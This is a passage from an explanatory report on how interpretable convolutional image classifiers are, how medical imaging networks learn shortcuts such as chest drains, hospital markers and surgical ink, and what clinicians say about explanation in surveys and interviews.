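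Later layers have proved harder to understand. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to the last group of layers in a modern CNN that sorts aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. Some features corresponded to cabin windows, landing gear or the struts between a biplane's wings. Others were mixed, including one that responded mainly to the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737 but sometimes to the area around the engine. Sharma also found that the evidence for a prediction was often spread over many features and several parts of the image, so a person who understood one feature would still know little about why the network classified an image as a particular aircraft.

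Researchers first searched for circuits by hand, as *EXP-CAM* (2025) recounts, and have since automated part of the search. The method in *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) finds the connections in a vision transformer that matter for recognising a given class. It can also find those behind typographic attacks, such as a paper label reading "iPod" that makes a model classify an apple as an iPod. This narrows down where to look, but someone still has to work out what the connections compute, as the Circuits team did for curves.

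### Are newer networks easier to read?

Larger networks could in principle be easier to understand, because they have room to give more concepts their own unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine models, ranging in size from InceptionV1 to a model with 89 million parameters. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

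More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses. In each trial, they saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then picked which of two new images activated it more. They were right about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They did no better on any newer model than on InceptionV1. They did worse when the examples came from feature visualisation, which suggests that ordinary photographs help people understand a unit better.

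The 80% came from an easy version of the task, in which the two new images were the most extreme in the collection. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it for two models with slightly less extreme images, taking the strongly activating one from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and fell almost to chance with feature visualisations. People had learned to recognise the images that activated a unit most, but this told them much less about how it responded to others.

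Even the easy scores were probably too high. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the nine strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the unit. Participants still did better than guessing, with 60.0% correct for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could use the weakly activating images to rule out the wrong answer. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer's score is further above its new baseline (26.4 percentage points, compared with 23 for ResNet-50).

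Colin and colleagues designed tests that participants could not pass by ruling out a wrong answer. Participants studied examples of a feature from a sparse autoencoder, then either clicked where they expected it in a new image or described it in words. The study covered six vision transformers and used 13,400 responses from 377 people. On the clicking test, where chance is 50, features from a transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 86. Features from four foundation models, three of them the same size and one with slightly smaller image patches, scored between 71 and 80. Models that performed better on other tasks did not have consistently more or less readable features.

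People were also poor judges of their own understanding. They felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, a foundation model that came last on both the clicking test and the agreement between different people's descriptions. A clinician could likewise find a feature's examples convincing and still misunderstand it. However, the participants were members of the public looking at everyday photographs, and radiologists might do better with X-rays. None of the six models was a CNN, so the study doesn't show whether recent CNNs are easier to read than old ones.

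### Shrinking a network to a readable size

Another approach is to make the network smaller before trying to understand it. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) started with a model of 60 million parameters that predicted how brain cells in macaque V4, a middle stage of visual processing, respond to images. They compressed it about 5,000 times, to about 12,000 parameters, with comparable accuracy.

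Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) give the details in a preprint of the same work, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*. They recorded from three monkeys and trained the large model on responses to about 78,000 images. The model explained about 60% of the variation in the responses of new cells, after correcting for noise. To compress it, they first used distillation, in which a small network learns to copy the outputs of a large one. They ran 12 million photographs through the large model and trained a five-layer network on its predictions. They then pruned this network, removing filters that contributed little and retraining the rest.

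This produced a separate compact model for each brain cell, typically with about 160 filters. These models explained about 55% of the variation. When the researchers trained the same small network directly on the recordings, it explained only 11%, because there was too little data. They therefore needed the large model to produce the small ones, even though most of its parameters turned out to be unnecessary.

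One compact model responded to small dots. The researchers expected to find filters shaped like dots, but there were none. Instead, four filters in the third layer each detected one of the rounded corners of a dot, and two others responded negatively to long edges. The network added their outputs position by position and applied ReLU, with different results for dots of different sizes:

- A small dot has its corners close together, so the four positive responses overlap and add up. It has no long edges, so little is subtracted and the output is high.
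- A large dot has its corners too far apart for the responses to overlap. Its long edges also trigger the two negative filters, and the output is low.
- A tiny dot activates the corner filters too weakly to produce a high output.

The researchers checked this by switching filters off. The model still distinguished dots by size after they removed 40 of the 54 filters in the third layer. Diagnostic CNNs lack this kind of explanation of which parts of the image matter, how the network combines them and when the output will be low.

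Cowley and colleagues explained only one preference of their network, and left aside filters that served other purposes, such as ignoring background textures. ARC's researchers studied a network many times smaller, with 432 parameters, and could not account for its full accuracy.

The method might not work as well for a diagnostic classifier. Each compact model predicts a single cell, which may respond to little more than dots or a certain texture. A network that detects pneumonia has to recognise a disease that looks different from patient to patient and distinguish it from other conditions, so it may need many more filters. ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain's Visual Neurons Actually Work* notes that even for the brain, nobody knows whether compression will scale beyond single cells and small groups.

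Pruning a diagnostic network could also make it miss rare diseases. Pruning removes the filters that matter least on average, and a filter for a rare disease may matter in only one image out of 10,000. A small loss of accuracy does no harm in a model of a monkey's brain cell, but in a diagnostic network it could consist entirely of missed cases of that disease. An explanation of the compact network would also apply only to that network, so a hospital that kept using the original would still not know how the original reached its answers.

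### What has this work found in medical networks?

Since 2025, several groups have applied sparse autoencoders to medical images. Most have studied foundation models, but *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) examined a CNN that detects masses and suspicious calcifications (small calcium deposits) in mammograms. The autoencoder converted the 2,048 activations at each position of the last layer into 16,384 features. In several cases, the network nearly matched its original AUC with as few as ten features per class kept and all the others set to zero.

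In example images with suspicious calcifications, seven of the top ten features were active inside the region that experts had marked, as a radiologist would hope. But the match was loose. The best feature for either condition scored 0.32 on a measure of how well a feature located the marked regions, where 1 is perfect. Another feature responded to a patch of background whether or not there were calcifications. Nakka takes this as evidence that the network partly relies on irrelevant features, but the experiment switched features off only in groups, so it did not show how much the background feature alone affected the result.

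In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale, with 909,873 CT and MRI images and two foundation models. They report that ten features recovered up to 87.8% of the original performance in recognising anatomy, which is an AUC of about 0.80 compared with the original 0.907. The percentage makes the result sound better than it is, because random guessing, with an AUC of 0.5, would already score 55% on the same measure. A language model then wrote descriptions of the 100 clearest features from each foundation model. When a separate run of the same model had to pick the right description out of five, it succeeded for 83 features from one foundation model and 70 from the other. No clinician checked the descriptions, and the images did not include diseased patients.

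*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoder features were less mixed than the raw activations of a chest X-ray model. *CXR-LanIC* (Tang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) built a classifier from about 5,000 such features. It predicts each of five findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, from a weighted sum of 20 to 50 features. A doctor could in principle read this sum like a long bedside score. But the features do not have names yet, and the review by radiologists is only planned. The features also depend partly on the text of the radiologist's report, which does not exist when a new X-ray arrives.

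Deployers, the people or institutions that decide to use a network's output in real work, can already choose what to test based on findings like these. If a manufacturer reports a feature that responds to the background of mammograms, a hospital can ask how accuracy changes when the background does, even if it doesn't understand the rest of the network.

Explaining one patient's result is harder. The method in *Mammo-FM* (2025) comes fairly close. It estimates how much each feature raises or lowers a breast cancer risk score by adding features in random orders and recording how the score changes with each addition. A radiologist might then learn that a certain feature had raised the score, but would still need to know what that feature had detected in this patient's mammogram. Its name would usually come from the images that activate it most, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that people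 who had studied such images were much worse at predicting a unit's response when the new images were even slightly less extreme. Most patients' mammograms will not be among the most extreme, so the name may be wrong for the image the radiologist is trying to understand.

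## What goes wrong when nobody can see what a network relies on?

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a robotics student at Carnegie Mellon University, let a neural network steer a Humvee through city streets. He had trained it by driving for a few minutes while it received camera images and a record of his steering. The network drove well until the Humvee approached a bridge and swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel to avoid a crash. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, he found the cause only after testing the network's responses to many different images. The network had been judging the road's direction from the grass beside it, and the bridge looked different.

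Pomerleau's network was a small network of an older type, without a CNN's sliding filters, but a CNN could have made the same mistake. On roads with grassy edges, a network that follows the grass steers as well as one that follows the road. Nobody could have told which one a network was following by watching it drive on those roads or by reading its parameters.

Researchers call a feature like the grass a shortcut. It predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with what the network is supposed to detect.

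### How a network learns a shortcut

Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax already show a drain. Suppose a training set has 500 X-rays with pneumothorax and 500 without, and a drain appears in 375 of the first group and 125 of the second. Then 75% of the X-rays with a drain show pneumothorax, compared with 25% of those without one.

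A network that outputs 0.5 for every image has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.69. If it learns to detect only drains, it can output 0.75 for images with a drain and 0.25 for the rest, which lowers the loss to 0.56. Gradient descent therefore strengthens filters that respond to drains. The network may also learn what a collapsed lung looks like, but a collapsed lung can be much harder to see than a drain.

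The developers then test the network on new patients from the same hospital, where drains are just as common among patients with pneumothorax. A network that detects only drains gets an AUC of 0.75 on this test without using the lungs. In an emergency department, however, patients with a newly collapsed lung have no drain yet. The network gives every patient a score of 0.25, so its AUC drops to 0.5, and it misses every case if the cut-off is 0.5.

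In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 on X-rays with these same proportions of drains. The network's AUC was 0.995 when the drain agreed with the label and 0.23 when it disagreed. An AUC of 0.23 means that a patient with pneumothorax and no drain scored higher than a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax only 23% of the time, far worse than guessing. The test set had only 100 images, but the results barely changed over ten training runs.

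### What testing at another hospital can catch

External validation means testing a model on data from places or equipment that supplied none of its training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) did this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a DenseNet-121 on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from these two hospitals and 0.815 on patients from a hospital network in Indiana.

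The network also did better on the two training hospitals combined than on either alone, where its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. This makes sense if it was partly recognising the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of those from NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set.

Zech and colleagues trained a CNN to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both places. They then used heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected an output. The heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left and right. But in a sample of NIH images, about 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough on its own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the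 tokens would not have hidden where an X-ray came from.

Zech and colleagues then varied how well a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia. They put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing each hospital's share of the cases.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
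|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia rates were equal at the training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. When the rates were unequal, it did better at the training hospitals and worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is the same whichever training hospital had the higher rate. A developer who had only the training hospitals' results would have chosen one of the networks that did worst in Indiana.

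The problem can also arise when a network is trained and used at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a CNN could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they reviewed images by hand.

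A drop in accuracy at a new site can have other causes. Pneumonia was labelled more liberally at Mount Sinai, for instance, than at the other sites. Zech and colleagues also found no significant drop in two of their five comparisons between internal and external tests. Accuracy can also fall without a change of institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 network had an AUC of 0.76 on one collection of chest X-rays but only 0.67 on a second collection from the same institution. External validation can show a hospital that a network is less accurate than advertised, but finding the reason takes more work.

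### Finding the cue by changing the image

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups announced networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; journal version 2021) rebuilt such networks and examined them. The training data typically combined images of COVID-19 patients from one source with images of healthy people or patients with other illnesses from another. In the main reconstruction, 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones from NIH's collection of 112,120. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly in that dataset.

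The first warning came when the networks lost half of their predictive performance on external data, X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the images all came from one region, but these networks also did badly on the original collection.

Heatmaps then suggested what the networks were using. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. To test the markers directly, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap raised the negative image's score by 13.85 before the final sigmoid, enough to take an output from 0.1% to 99.9%. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive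 and the reverse. It changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and altered the image borders.

Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that DeGrave and Janizek audited hundreds of models and found that the architecture made little difference, while changing the data mattered much more. A simpler CNN and a logistic regression on features from a pretrained network lost as much accuracy on new data as the larger models. Readable models can also learn misleading patterns. One treated asthma as protective in patients with pneumonia, but doctors could see that pattern in the model.

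These COVID-19 networks probably did not harm many patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent". At least one network had reached several hospitals, possibly only for research.

Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a skin cancer CNN that was already on the market. It was approved as a medical device in Europe and had been trained on more than 120,000 images. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, drew on the skin beside each one with a violet surgical marker, and photographed it again. They then cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink.

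| Photographs | Melanomas detected, of 23 | False alarms, of 107 harmless moles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms, reducing specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%. The AUC hardly reflects this, because the ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas and left their ranking mostly intact. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink had been more common on melanomas in the training images. This is plausible, since doctors mark lesions they plan to remove, but the experiment did not test it. Heatmaps also linked the ink to the false alarms.

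An external test would have missed this fault if its photographs contained no ink. The researchers found it because they already suspected the ink and changed only that. Nobody would run this kind of experiment to test a cue they had not thought of.

### Cues that travel with the patient

Some shortcuts still work at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that CNNs could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at hospitals that had supplied no training data. If COVID-19 is more common among men at both the training hospitals and a new one, a network that relies partly on sex will keep some of its accuracy at the new hospital and look more reliable than it is. The researchers therefore warn that external validation, which tests a network on data from other hospitals, may not be enough on its own.

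Race may be another such cue. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a task radiologists generally consider impossible. On chest X-rays, the networks achieved an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99, including at hospitals outside the training data.

The researchers tried to find out how the networks did it, mostly without success:

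- Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses gave 0.61 at most.
- Clipping the brightest pixels, to remove information about bone density, left the AUC at about 0.95.
- Filtering out everything except fine detail made the images unrecognisable as X-rays, yet the networks still performed well.
- In most cases, one ninth of the image was almost as good as the whole.
- After the researchers covered the regions that heatmaps highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above.

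In the other cases, heatmaps or altered images led researchers to at least one cue that a person could name. In this case researchers found no such cue, so they could not tell radiologists what to look out for.

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to recognise race, so their results do not show that a network trained to find disease uses race. They suspect that some do, because earlier studies found that chest X-ray networks wrongly marked Black patients as healthy more often than white patients. Networks may not recognise race equally well in every type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted race less accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart and did not generalise well to another institution. The networks seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data.

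The difference between what a network can detect and what it uses also matters in the oddest of these cases. In 2024, Hill, Koback and Schilling of Dartmouth Health trained a small CNN, ResNet18, to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided refried beans or beer. The collection had more than 25,000 images (Popular Science, *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*). The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer (Health Imaging, *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*).

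Knee X-rays don't show what someone eats or drinks, so the researchers knew from the start that the network had to be using other information. It may have been using signs of which clinic took the X-ray. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) could identify the clinical centre with over 95% accuracy in the same collection, and patients differed between centres. If people at one centre drink less beer, a network that recognises the centre can predict beer drinking better than chance.

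The same data could have produced a plausible result just as easily. If the network had predicted, with an AUC of 0.73, which patients would need a knee replacement, few readers would have suspected that it relied on the clinic. The predictions about beans came with heatmaps, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) calls spurious. If the label had been medical, a heatmap on a knee joint would probably have reassured many doctors.

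### How common are shortcuts in current networks?

Nobody has a good estimate of how many networks in use rely on shortcuts, because most medical imaging studies do not test for them. Researchers who have tested for shortcuts have often found them, including in large pretrained models.

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (*RoentMod*, 2025) tested four chest X-ray models, two of them foundation models. They built a program that adds signs of a chosen disease to a real X-ray and leaves the rest of the patient's anatomy largely unchanged. Starting from normal X-rays, they added one finding at a time and recorded how the models' scores for the other findings changed. If a network judges each disease by its own signs, adding a lung mass should barely change its hernia score.

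In all four models, adding one finding changed the scores for the others. In the foundation model ELIXR-B, scores for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentile points when the researchers added a different finding. The other foundation model, Ark+, was the least affected, but a lung mass still raised its scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 points. The models seem to have learned partly that a patient who is ill in one way is likely to be ill in others. This is often true and would help on most external tests, but it makes a high pneumonia score weaker evidence of pneumonia.

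These figures may overstate the fault. Radiologists who checked 800 edited images considered 93% of them realistic, but the program often enlarged the heart when it was supposed to add something else. A higher score for an enlarged heart was correct in those images.

A network pretrained on more images can still rely on shortcuts. Kina and Petersen trained small classifiers on top of two foundation models without changing the models' own parameters. The classifiers did better than the DenseNet, but still scored patients with drains too high and those without too low. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which presents a toolkit for detecting shortcuts, warns that one shortcut in a pretrained model can spread to many products built on it.

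Better data seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. In COVIDx, an early public dataset compiled by computer scientists, these networks could tell COVID-19 images from others by sharpness and contrast. They detected no such shortcuts in three datasets curated by medical professionals, though those datasets could still contain other kinds.

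### How well can developers remove them?

If developers know what the shortcut is, they can often weaken it. Cooke and colleagues trained a new network on real X-rays together with edited versions of them, so that one disease predicted the others less strongly. Its AUC rose by 3 to 19% on new images from two collections, and improved for five of six findings in external tests. The network also learned a milder, opposite bias. It tended to underestimate a second disease when one was already present, because each edited image had only one added disease.

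Kina and Petersen left their trained DenseNet as it was and corrected its scores afterwards. In the example with 1,000 X-rays, a score of 0.75 for a patient with a drain reflects only the drain, and so does a score of 0.25 for a patient without one. The correction turns both into 0.5. It does this by converting scores separately for the two groups, as if pneumothorax were equally common in each:

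| Original score | Corrected, with a drain | Corrected, without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Two patients with the same original score of 0.60 can therefore end up with very different scores. The version that Kina and Petersen used on the DenseNet raised its AUC from 0.23 to 0.73 for images where the drain disagreed with the label. Where the drain agreed, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73, but the lower figure is a fairer measure of how well the network detects pneumothorax from the lungs. The network had evidently learned something about pneumothorax as well, but the drain had a stronger effect on its scores. Earlier methods, most of which try to make the network itself ignore the shortcut, have had only partial success.

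*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) argues against removing every trace of a hospital or scanner from a network. A network may be able to recognise the hospital without using it for a diagnosis, and deleting that information can also delete useful medical information. Deletion may also fail. When the Dartmouth team tried to remove differences between sites and X-ray machines, their networks found other patterns. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes these attempts as "only marginally successful".

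Kina and Petersen's correction also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, so someone must first have recognised drains as a problem and recorded them. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, try to avoid this requirement, because shortcuts are hard to identify in advance. They train a "teacher" network on a small set of relevant images and use its intermediate layers to guide a second network, which learns from a large dataset that contains the shortcut. This could reduce the need to label every shortcut, but developers would still have to find a small set of images from which the teacher does not learn the same shortcut.

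## What do clinicians and operators say holds them back?

The chest drains and the violet ink give radiologists good reason to ask what a network relies on before using it, but clinicians may also hesitate because a tool is slow, raises too many false alarms or has never been tested at their hospital. In surveys and interviews, their answers depend heavily on the question. Nearly all clinicians agree that explanation matters when a survey asks about it, but they mention it much less when describing what bothers them about software they already use.

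Few of these studies are specifically about CNNs. Most cover "AI" in general or one product, and some of the products analyse heart tracings or patient records instead of images. The results apply to CNNs only if clinicians feel much the same about opaque software of any design.

### Questions about explanation alone

For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians from intensive care and emergency departments. Developers had begun to build explainable models, hoping to win doctors' trust, and the researchers wanted to turn clinicians' needs into technical properties that such models should have. They therefore asked which explanations would be useful, and largely assumed that explanation would help adoption.

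Later surveys asked clinicians whether explanation matters to them. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 intensive care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, of whom 43 rated transparency as very important and the other 14 as important. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (2024) surveyed German anaesthesiologists and internists, and more than 70% fully agreed that they wanted to retrace the steps an algorithm had taken. That survey concerned software that predicts what an unconscious patient would have wanted, so the doctors may have had moral reasons for wanting to see the steps, and those reasons would not apply to a fracture detector.

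Nobody at Emory had to give up accuracy or time in return for transparency, so the unanimous yes does not show how much respondents would sacrifice for it. They also rated most other items highly. For example, 91% considered it important that a tool not disrupt their work.

In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) had ten radiologists from eight UK institutions try tools that explain their recommendations before rating them. Each radiologist examined scans of three lung cancer patients and judged how far the disease had spread. For each patient, they saw a recommended stage and then a heatmap, a plot of learned features or a decision tree explaining it. They then rated how likely they would be to adopt such a tool, compared with one that gave no explanation. All ten preferred the heatmap to no explanation, nine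 preferred the feature plot and eight preferred the decision tree.

The study probably overstates how useful explanations are. A consultant radiologist, not an AI, prepared the recommendations and explanations from real reports, and a real network's explanations might make less clinical sense. The ten participants also co-wrote the paper, and they had no chance to build trust in an unexplained tool by using it. They welcomed the explanations but changed only one of about 30 staging decisions after seeing one. Six liked the heatmap best, mainly because it was easy to use, even though it gave little insight into why the system had chosen a particular stage.

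### Explanation beside other needs

Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich for *From resistance to reliance* (2026). All 18 had used AI in clinical work or research. The researchers counted how many radiologists mentioned each factor that affected their trust in a tool or their willingness to use it.

| Factor | Radiologists who mentioned it, of 18 |
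|---|---|
| Time the tool takes or saves | 18 |
| Accuracy and reliability | 17 |
| Institution behind the tool | 16 |
| Human oversight | 15 |
| Ease of use | 13 |
| Evidence of performance, such as large trials | 11 |
| Transparency | 9 |

These are counts of mentions, so a radiologist who mentioned both accuracy and transparency may have cared more about transparency. But the interviewers' guide also covered transparency, so the nine who did not mention it had a chance to. Most participants also ranked accuracy and reliability as the most important criteria. Two said that even a very accurate tool would not be worth using if it slowed them down much, and one of them gave ten minutes per scan as an example. Three others would accept some delay if it helped patients.

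Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees in one metropolitan area for *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*. Of the 46, 42 said that explainability was necessary for trust. Yet most also said that a model without explanations could have a place in their work if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. When judging a model's outputs, they put its performance first, its confidence second and the quality of its explanations third.

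Perhaps the respondents distinguish between trusting a model and using one, as people do with a weather forecast. They may also have agreed with each statement separately, without noticing that the statements conflicted. About half had no significant experience with machine learning, so many were probably describing tools they had never used.

The survey also covered the danger of shortcuts. Of the about 14 senior radiologists, 86% were worried about bias in the training data, compared with 45% of the trainees. Only half of the senior group thought an explainable model would be better at revealing such bias, though explanations are supposed to help with this. The other half were unsure.

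Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 23 UK clinicians about software that interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Most did not need to know how a future algorithm reached its decision, as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. An emergency doctor said, "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less," because there was already too much to take in. This result is more credible because the researchers were developing an explainable algorithm and had reason to hope for a different answer.

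However, nobody can guarantee a network's accuracy at a hospital where it has never been tested, as the pneumonia network's weaker results in Indiana showed. A clinician who would accept a black box that was certain to be accurate might still want reasons for a real network's output.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Implementation of AI in radiology* (Gotta, Grünewald and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 169 German physicians who refer patients to radiologists. Asked what would most influence their trust in AI, 56.3% chose transparency, 25.0% legal responsibility and 11.7% data protection. The reported answers include neither accuracy nor time, the two factors that radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich mentioned most, so the survey shows that these physicians put transparency ahead of liability and privacy, but not whether they would put it ahead of accuracy. Their role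 may also have influenced their answers, since a general practitioner usually cannot check a radiology result against their own reading of the scan and may depend more on an explanation of how it was produced.

### What clinicians want to understand

"Transparency" means several things in these studies. In Gotta and colleagues' survey, it included disclosure of the training data. For the radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich, it meant knowing who had made a tool, how they had made it, how it reached its conclusions, and what might make it fail. Most of these radiologists said they did not need the full technical details and might not be able to follow them.

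Many compared AI to CT and MRI scanners. They use these machines every day without a physicist's knowledge, but they understand enough to notice when something goes wrong and identify the problem. One radiologist said that without that basic understanding, all you can tell people is "sometimes it works, sometimes it doesn't", which reflects badly on the radiologist.

The comparison supports a modest demand for working knowledge rather than a reason behind every output. But a radiologist who cannot explain a strange distortion in an MRI image can usually call a physicist who can, while there may be no expert who can explain a strange score from a CNN. Clinicians could still use testing to learn which conditions make the network fail, and this might be enough for troubleshooting.

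Clinicians who ask for an explanation are sometimes asking for evidence. Darla and colleagues showed 11 clinicians mock alerts that recommended a different intravenous fluid for a patient. Seven preferred a version with a fuller rationale and a link to the study behind it. Such a link can show that the recommendation helps patients without revealing how the model works, so a manufacturer could add one to a completely opaque network.

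Dutch clinicians also cared more about what to do with an output than about how the model worked. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians wanted guidance on acting on an output within their usual routine, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, but said they had little legal or organisational support for dealing with an uncertain or wrong output.

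The ambiguity is greatest in the largest of these surveys of clinicians. For *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, Ratnaparkhi, Moore and colleagues (2025) surveyed 941 physicians at US teaching institutions in 2023, including 20 diagnostic radiologists. Only 146 knew that their workplace allowed them to use AI. Of the other 795, 651 (82%) said they would use it if allowed. For most of these physicians, the immediate obstacle was not having permission or not knowing whether they had it.

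The remaining 144 would not use AI even with permission. They could give more than one reason, and the most common were an insufficient understanding of AI (84) and distrust of its accuracy (81). Ratnaparkhi and colleagues respond to the first by recommending methods such as heatmaps, which they hope will counter the perception of AI as a black box. But a physician who chose "insufficient understanding" may never have learned what a neural network is, which would be technical illiteracy in Burrell's sense rather than a complaint about opacity. The survey did not define AI or test what the physicians knew about it, so its results don't show how many of the 84 were concerned about opacity. Even if all of them were, they would make up only about 11% of the 795 who were asked whether they would use AI.

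Among all 941 physicians, the most common reservations about AI were clinical errors (79%) and the repetition of human biases (62%). The leading incentives to use it were proof of success in clinical practice (81%) and better integration into their work (73%). Explanations might help expose errors and biases, but a clinical trial can prove that a network succeeds even if nobody understands how it works.

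### Complaints about tools in use

People who use a tool every day can describe its problems. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read head scans remotely for hospitals across the United States. The radiologists use software that marks suspected bleeding in or around the brain.

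| Statement | Radiologists who agreed, of 65 |
|---|---|
| I trust the output when it agrees with my own reading | 33 |
| The tool fits smoothly into our workflow | 32 |
| The tool correctly identifies most haemorrhages | 21 |
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override it | 21 |
| I would recommend that we continue to use it | 19 |
| False alarms are rare enough to be acceptable | 12 |
| The tool has reduced my reading time | 7 |
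| I trust the output when it conflicts with my first impression | 2 |

None of the 15 statements in the survey was about explanations, so it cannot show how many radiologists felt the lack of one. In their free-text comments, the radiologists mentioned false alarms most often (22 comments), followed by doubts about the tool's value (13) and late or missing results (seven). Many thought they knew what had caused the false alarms, such as calcium deposits, streaks in the image or a patient who had moved. They disliked the time it took to check and dismiss each one.

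Opacity may matter more when the tool's result conflicts with the radiologist's reading. A colleague who sees a haemorrhage that the radiologist has missed can point to it and argue the case, whereas the software can only mark an area, and some respondents wanted the marking to be more precise. This may partly explain why only two radiologists trusted the tool over their first impression. But with so many false alarms, radiologists would often be sensible to trust their own reading even if the software gave reasons.

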